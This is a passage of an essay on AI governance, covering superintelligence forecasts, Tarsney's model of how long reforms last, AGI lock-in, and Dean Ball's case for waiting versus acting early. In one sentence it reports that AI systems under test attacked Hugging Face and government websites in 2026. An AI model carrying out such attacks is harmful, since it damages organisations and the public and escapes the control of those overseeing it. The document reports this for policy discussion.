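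According to O'Sullivan, such a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Investors put money into superintelligence because they hear that it is close, and young researchers go where the money is. Governments hold back from regulating because they don't want to handicap their own companies, or because they fear China. Other kinds of AI then get less money and talent, and the prediction looks better founded than it was. He would rather have citizens' assemblies decide on controversial uses of AI. He also wants developers to have to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research.

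The Mechanize essay fits O'Sullivan's description closely, since Barnett and colleagues end it by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. But a person can profit from a forecast that is true, so the evidence still needs checking. O'Sullivan also writes that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps slipping into the future. That was fair for much of the twentieth century, but since 2020 the median date on Metaculus has moved decades closer.

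O'Sullivan also treats people who call superintelligence inevitable and people who warn about it as one group. Some company leaders do both. But anyone who campaigns for a treaty to stop superintelligence must think governments could stop it, and the international limits he favours are close to what these campaigners want. His objection is strongest against people who argue "this is coming, so we should build it", because they present their own decision as a fact about the world.

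### How long a difference lasts

Even if people choose a reform and achieve it, it can disappear within a few generations. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) offers a simple model of this. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.) If events that would erase a reform's effects occur at a constant rate r, the chance that those effects survive for t years is e^(−rt). The chance of surviving 300 years is 5% at a rate of 1% a year and 74% at a rate of 0.1% a year.

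| Rate of erasure per year | Chance of surviving 300 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

An action can stop making a difference in two ways. Suppose campaigners persuade a country to abolish the death penalty in 2030. A later government might bring it back. Or the country might have abolished it in 2050 anyway, in which case the campaign made a difference for only 20 years, even if the abolition lasts forever. If the yearly chance of a reversal is 0.5%, and the yearly chance that abolition would have come without the campaign is 2%, then r is their sum, 2.5%, and the chance that the campaign still matters after 300 years is about one in 1,800.

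Even human extinction might make less permanent difference than it seems. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would then do about 75% less good than it first appears.

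Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction could lower the risk by two chances in 100 trillion, a deliberately cautious estimate. Reducing the risk does more expected good if r is below about one in 7,400 a year, assuming humanity goes on to settle the stars, or below about one in 83 million a year if it stays on Earth. With more generous assumptions about what the money achieves and how much value Earth will support, the Earth-bound limit rises to about 0.6% a year. These limits on r apply only from 1,000 years ahead, where he starts the far future.

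Nobody knows r, so the chance of survival has to be averaged over its possible values. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After 1,000 years, the chance of survival is close to zero in the first case and 90% in the second, so overall it is about 45%. Averaging the two rates first would instead give an r of about 0.5% and a chance of survival below 1%. Long-lasting effects therefore depend mostly on the possibility that r is very low. Tarsney finds that this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism, but may leave it dependent on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people regard as a bad basis for decisions.

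He also observes that some differences last easily. Anyone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. It is harder to find a difference that both lasts and matters. Someone who knew the true odds of every consequence could surely find one, so he thinks the problem is more our ignorance than our lack of power.

### Whether AGI could make arrangements permanent

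The rate r could change over time, and AGI might lower it a great deal. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of somebody's values, and to build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years.

Part of the reason is that machines can copy digital information almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy of a symbol has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If a machine keeps three copies and restores the majority version every year, the symbol is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million per year. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be stored in different places. Human traditions have no comparable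 protection, because each generation learns them from the last and changes them a little.

MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world might use AGI to enforce a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, give it control over the police and the army, and store copies in many places. Whenever later systems might have drifted, the government would reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle questions about the American constitution. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty.

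AGI could also remove ordinary causes of change. One is the death of rulers. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into computers, he might have gone on ruling, with copies of himself in every important job. Another is that children disagree with their parents. People who can design their successors could choose what those successors value. MacAskill thinks the subjects of such a regime would probably support it sincerely, because they had been designed to. And once society had invented nearly everything it could, new technologies would no longer upset the existing order.

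History gives little direct support for the idea that the long-run future can be settled in advance, since regimes that meant to last forever have all changed or fallen. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. The comparison works only if something slows change in society as friction slows the ball, and he thinks new technology will. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

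A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values. They might fight or compete forever, and natural selection among them could keep changing the outcome. MacAskill's argument covers one possible exception, in which defenders have a large advantage, for example because star systems are very hard to invade, and each institution could keep what it started with. Nobody knows whether defence will be that easy.

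Preserving a constitution is different from preserving what it means in practice. If Madison could be consulted today, somebody would have to explain to him what a data centre is, and his answer might depend on who explained it. Keeping copies guards against accidents, but less well against a clever saboteur with access to all of them. Lock-in also requires people to know how to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. If they get this slightly wrong, they may make permanent something that nobody wanted. Finally, showing that lock-in is feasible, like showing that Mercury could be taken apart to build solar collectors, doesn't show that it is likely to happen.

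MacAskill's case does not need every mechanism to work perfectly. Following Finnveden and colleagues, he defines lock-in loosely, as a point after which the long-run outcome for some feature of society is much less uncertain. This definition covers cases where rulers could change course but never want to. Even a century in which r fell only from 1% to 0.1% would be a huge change from the rest of history.

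### One moment of choice

Lock-in would make the far future easier to predict and, for a while, easier to choose. Suppose that a reform has a 1% chance of being undone each year until 2060, and that AGI-based institutions then cut that yearly chance to 0.001%. A reform made in 2030 would have a 74% chance of surviving until 2060, and if it did, it would almost certainly still be in place in 2500. Without the lock-in, its chance of lasting until 2500 would be about 0.9%.

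If lock-in had happened by 2060, people then could also describe many of the laws of 2500 by reading their own, which nobody can do now. Popper's argument against such foresight relied on new knowledge changing how people live, but lock-in would prevent new knowledge from changing whatever had become fixed. Someone in 2026 still couldn't say what those laws would be, only that they would probably last.

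People born after 2060 would have almost no choice about a future fixed before then. If a government had been able to make its laws permanent in 1800, women might still be unable to vote, and many people at the time would have considered the matter settled. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' certainty, which is one reason to keep options open.

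Not everyone alive in 2060 would get to choose. If a few officials or company executives controlled the first AGI-based institutions, they would make the choice. O'Sullivan's concern about who decides would then matter for much longer than he had in mind. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the decades before then, perhaps no human would be able to choose, and whatever competition happened to favour would become permanent.

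Even a small chance of lock-in would matter a lot to anyone hoping to influence the year 2500. If the chance is only 10% and the other figures are the same as before, a reform made in 2030 has about an 8% chance of surviving until 2500, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of lock-in. This assumes that whoever fixes society's course in 2060 keeps the reforms already in place, but they might prefer to start over.

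## Planning ahead or responding to events

People who want to steer a new technology have to choose when to act. Early on, steering is easy because few people depend on the technology, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980.

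In 1910, for example, a city council could have laid out its suburbs so that few people would need a car, but hardly any councillors foresaw smog or two-hour commutes. By 1970 both problems were obvious, but millions of people had already bought homes they could reach only by car.

AI companies have faced the same difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave dangerously on its own, but didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers.

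Most technologies also have a period in between, when people can foresee the effects and changing course is still practical. For cars it lasted decades. Nobody knows how long it will last for AI, and much of the disagreement about planning ahead is about its length.

### Muddling through

The older case for small steps comes from Charles Lindblom, who defended "muddling through" in a 1959 article. He thought no official facing a complicated problem like inflation could do what theory recommends, which is to list and rank every goal that matters, such as full employment and stable prices, and then compare every possible policy. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They can roughly predict what a small change will do because they have seen similar changes before, and if it goes wrong they can correct it with the next one.

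Like Popper's piecemeal reforms, small steps also let people act together without agreeing on a long-term goal. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the United States wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives hoped that extending it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions, so both could vote for the same bill.

Lindblom admitted that officials who work this way can overlook an excellent policy because it isn't close to the present one. Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied in 1964 that muddling through suits only fairly stable conditions. He thought present policies had to be working tolerably well, and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them could change too much. AI could change both. An official who has spent years adjusting unemployment benefits knows little about what to do if most jobs disappear, and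 the AI systems that caused the problem may also offer ways of governing that nobody has tried.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, defended responding to events in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more and worried that AI companies might become far too powerful, but he still opposed most proposals for regulating AI.

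Ball thinks democratic government is supposed to react to events, because the public should want something before the government does it. His months in the White House also convinced him that it is very hard for the American government to act any other way. But voters can want protection from things that haven't happened yet, as when they pay for flood barriers, so a government that prepares isn't necessarily ignoring them.

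Ball would bet in financial markets on his picture of the future, but 60% or 70% confidence isn't enough for him to recommend policies that affect many people. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, compared him to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would personally choose another, and suggested that patients might prefer to hear the doctor's best guess. Ball answered that he wouldn't act on his guesses even if he were emperor of the world, because he distrusts his own intuitions.

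Laws can reasonably be held to a higher standard than investments because a mistaken law harms other people and may stay in force for decades, while an investor who turns out to be wrong loses their own money and can sell tomorrow. Distrust of forecasts alone doesn't justify the higher standard, since a careful forecaster's 60% should already account for the reasons to doubt it.

Ball calls this danger path dependence. Companies and officials organise themselves around a rule, which makes it harder to change. He gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a post on his blog Hyperdimensional, Ball says this threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He also fears larger mistakes. Restricting open models, which anyone can download and run,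 might leave a few companies with enormous power, though he admits that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea. An agency set up to prevent catastrophes might also attract teachers' unions and other groups that want to use its powers to protect jobs.

The right rule may depend on unanswered technical questions. Today's AI models learn very little from experience once training ends. Engineers might fix this by giving a model an enormous working memory, and Ball thinks the rules could then stay much as they are. They might instead build a model that keeps changing itself as it works. Such a model could pass its safety tests in March and behave quite differently by June, which would make testing before release much less useful.

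Ball's best evidence against early rules is the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after long conversations about it with ChatGPT. Ball says that SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and his own Action Plan had all left out children's safety. This is slightly unfair to the AI Act, which bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age. But the Act doesn't seem to have been written with this kind of harm in mind, and in the United States families could already sue AI companies without any new law.

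Finally, Ball expects AGI to change government itself, so he sees little point in extending ageing institutions to govern a technology that may soon make better ones possible.

### His exceptions, and a change of mind

Ball favours early action when people understand a threat well and have some idea of the remedy. His clearest example is quantum computing. Mathematicians are practically certain that a large quantum computer could break the encryption most people rely on, so cryptographers have designed replacements, the US government has set standards for them, and Apple has put one into iMessage. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group, though those threats are less clearly defined. He also supports protection for whistleblowers and laws that require AI companies to disclose how they assess and reduce serious risks.

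Ball applied this approach to California's AI bills. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, strongly at first and then moderately as its sponsors amended it. He said publicly that he would change his position if AI models showed "system 2 reasoning", the ability to reflect, notice mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, within about a month of the final amendments. After trying it for a few weeks, Ball decided it met his condition. The next year he supported SB 53, a successor that requires large developers to document catastrophic risks and any steps they take against them.

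Ball says the delay did little harm, because no catastrophe has occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence, because a precaution against a rare disaster can be worth taking even if the disaster doesn't happen that year.

In the same interview, Wiblin said that nobody seemed to have offered an attractive picture of society after superintelligence that wouldn't soon fall apart, and called this "very troubling". Wiblin attributes the remark to Ball in a summary, but made it himself in the conversation. Ball agreed that such questions deserve concern, but said people were too far from understanding the problem to solve it. Ball made a similar admission himself a year later.

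### What Ball has argued in 2026

Ball still opposed binding safety standards in February 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he considers what happens as AI takes over more AI research. The possibilities range from just getting better models every month or two to superintelligence within a couple of years at most. He calls this uncertainty the most important fact for policymakers, and thinks any standards they designed now would probably make safety worse.

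However, Ball asked for more than disclosure. California requires AI companies to publish safety policies but has no way of checking that they follow them. Investors would likewise have little reason to trust Walmart's published income if nobody audited it. Ball wants private organisations, under federal supervision, to start checking AI companies' compliance within a year or two.

By June, Ball was describing the years up to about the end of 2025 as "easy mode" for AI governance (*That Untravell'd World*). In an interview that month (Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), he said that companies will increasingly make the most important decisions before they release a model, when rules about released products don't apply. He joined OpenAI on July 6 (FAI, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). New rules would bind his new employer, although he made his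 main arguments before he took the job.

Ball's work at OpenAI involves a good deal of description. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how a free society should change so that people keep their rights once governments no longer need human soldiers, officials or taxpayers. He offers principles instead of describing a final state, such as that human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs and that collective action against serious risks should be as narrow as possible. He promises to explain how to balance these principles "in as concrete terms as possible", and expects this to take a lot of forecasting.

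Ball addressed the missing picture of society in an October lecture. "What we lack instead is a positive vision for our institutional future," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He also expected people to build much of AI governance "in a state of crisis". That prediction is in tension with his advice to wait, since the point of waiting is to make better-informed decisions, and people in a crisis often make worse ones.

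### When there is no time to react

Reacting works only if the problem leaves time to react. A city can let companies rent out electric scooters, see where people leave them and then write parking rules. An engineered pandemic could do too much harm for a city to wait and see in the same way. Rapid change also makes reacting harder. If AI systems did ten years of research every six months, a law that took two years to pass would come after 40 years' worth of research at the old rate.

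Amodei believes the first steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses.

Events in 2026 support both sides. During the summer, AI systems under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the public did not yet have access to these models, so checks at release would have come too late. They want rules for development itself. Their proposal responds to events, which is sensible only because the damage was limited enough to leave time for a second attempt. The Institute for Law & AI draws the same conclusion about timing. It wants mandatory incident reports and a government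 able to respond "in place before the next major incident".

Many decisions may also come at once, which is why MacAskill thinks muddling through will fail. Amodei's essay alone proposes changes in product safety, taxation, drug approval, civil liberties and foreign policy. If a legislature can pass two major AI laws a year and eight urgent problems appear in the same month, it will take four years to deal with them all, even if it would have had plenty of time to deal with any one of them.

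Governments can move quickly when they want to, but haste has risks. In his June interview with Cognitive Revolution, Ball complained that American officials had imposed worldwide export controls on leading AI models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared the Americans would do this, switching the models off when they got angry.

A reader of Hyperdimensional objected that inaction during a critical period also commits society to a course that is hard to change later. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more open to corporate interests, so by the time people know which policy is right, they may be unable to pass it. Wiblin added that officials can learn from trying a rule early, and that AI will keep changing, so there may never be a time when everything is clear.

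### How much waiting is worth

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to come mainly from AI systems acting on their own or mainly from the few companies that control them, and each case needs a different rule. The right rule gains 100 units of benefit and the wrong one loses 20. If the government waits, it learns which case it faces and can pick the right rule. But with probability q, it will have lost its chance to act by then and will gain nothing.

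If nobody can undo an early rule, acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20, or 40. Waiting is worth 100(1 − q), so acting now is better when q is above 0.6.

Now suppose the government can replace a wrong rule as long as the chance to act remains. It still loses the 20, because companies have already spent money obeying the wrong rule, but it has a 1 − q chance of gaining 100 from the right one. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20 + 100(1 − q)), or 90 − 50q, which is more than waiting is worth when q is above 0.2.

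| Chance that waiting loses the opportunity (q) | Act now, permanent rule | Act now, replaceable rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 40 | 50 | 20 |

When q is between 20% and 60%, the best choice depends on whether people can undo the rule. Ball and Wiblin could agree that q is 40% and still disagree about whether to act, if Ball thinks early rules are hard to change and Wiblin thinks legislators will fix them. They would then do better to argue about how to write laws that are easy to change than about when superintelligence will arrive. Collingridge similarly recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong.

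Legislators can make rules easier to change by giving a law an expiry date or letting an agency update technical details without a new vote. Ball has also suggested applying rules to companies that spend more than, say, a billion dollars a year on AI development, instead of to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks computing thresholds become outdated, whereas large companies already track their research spending for tax purposes. But lobbyists can weaken easily changed rules as readily as officials can improve them, and companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the requirement to disappear.

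The answer also depends on how much the wrong rule would lose. If it lost 60 instead of 20, acting now would be better only when q was above 0.8 for a permanent rule or 0.6 for a replaceable one. If it lost 100, waiting would be at least as good as acting now, whatever the value of q. Ball's worry that a bad rule could bring about the world its authors feared concerns a loss of that size.

Officials who wait for a crisis may still choose the wrong rule. If they did so one time in five, waiting would be worth only 76(1 − q), and even a permanent early rule would be better once q passed about 0.47.

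The model leaves out harm that occurs while the government waits, and anything the government might learn by trying a rule. Nobody knows the value of q, and the model treats it as fixed, although a wrong rule could create interest groups that block its replacement, and good preparation could give the government longer to act. The problem might also take a third form that nobody has thought of.

### Commitments with triggers

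Someone who finds both early rules and waiting too risky can decide now how to respond if a particular event occurs. People in AI policy call this an if-then commitment. For example, a company might promise that if outside testers find that a model gives beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until the model no longer does so. Such a commitment needs an observable sign, a prepared response, and a person or body to judge whether the sign has appeared.

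Ball's promise about SB 1047 was a small commitment of this kind, and he kept it. It was also rather loose, because "System 2 reasoning" would not pass the clairvoyance test and Ball alone judged whether o1 had shown it. This does little harm when one writer is deciding which bill to support, but a company whose profits depend on the answer shouldn't be the one to decide whether its condition has been met.

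People who agree to wait for evidence can disagree about whether it has arrived if they haven't said what would count as enough. Anthropic and Ball both supported disclosure laws in 2025 and wanted to learn more before going further. In February 2026 Ball still thought it was too early for binding standards. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here". He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. Neither man had said beforehand how much evidence would justify this step, so both can say they followed the evidence.

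A trigger also has to come early enough. If a response takes 18 months to build and the danger follows six months after the warning sign, a government that starts work at the sign will be a year late. It has to choose an earlier sign or build part of the response in advance. Strict commitments, on the other hand, might force a company to stop useful work over a false alarm. Ball has some sympathy for AI companies that want serious plans without very rigid promises. A fair compromise would be to commit in advance to the sign and the first response, such as a 60-day pause and an outside review, and leave the later steps open.

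### Measures for most futures, and watching for change

Some measures are worth taking under almost any forecast. This is the idea behind robust decision making, and Ball calls it a "no regrets" approach. Disclosure by AI companies helps whether the main danger turns out to be rogue AI or carelessly made products. Better defences against disease would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

For biosecurity, Ball recommends several imperfect layers of defense. AI companies watch for dangerous requests, firms that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they ask for, health agencies look for new pathogens, and manufacturers stand ready to make vaccines. If three layers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, 0.8% would get past all three. Real attackers would look for weaknesses that the layers share, so the true figure would be higher, but still much lower than the 20%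 that would get past a single layer.

Critics of the Action Plan complained that a "no regrets" document avoids hard choices. Ball defends the approach for now, but accepts that people will eventually have to choose between more safety and faster progress, a choice that measures suited to every future can't settle.

They can still improve the conditions for making it, however. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomes proposals that would help people monitor the AI industry and slow it down or change its course in a crisis. One such proposal is the Institute for Law & AI's "radical optionality". As Import AI describes it, governments would require disclosure, protect whistleblowers and train auditors now, but hold off on heavier regulation. In the model above, suppose q is 50% and nobody can undo an early rule. Waiting is then worth 50 units. If this kind of preparation cut q to 20%, waiting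 would be worth 80 units, so the preparation would be worth up to 30.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. A labour ministry that collects monthly figures on jobs lost to AI, as Amodei recommends, gains little if it doesn't know how high a number should worry it.

Each approach needs different descriptions of the future.

| Approach | Descriptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Early rules | a forecast reliable enough to justify the rule, and a plan for correcting it |
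| Commitments with triggers | forecasts of when the sign will appear and how soon danger will follow, and a plan for the response |
| Measures for most futures | several contrasting scenarios in which to test each measure |
| Monitoring | scenarios that suggest what to watch, and short-range forecasts to compare with the results |
| Reacting to events | a plan that somebody has already written, and some vision of what to protect |

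Ball admires Michael Oakeshott and Friedrich Hayek, who thought of society as having no overall goal and no one steering it. But he also told 80,000 Hours that if everyone shared this attitude, people would probably have died out long ago. He names human liberty, agency and property as things to preserve through whatever changes come. These priorities count against some responses to a crisis, such as requiring a government licence for every large computer. They help much less in deciding who should own the machines if hardly anyone can earn a living by working.
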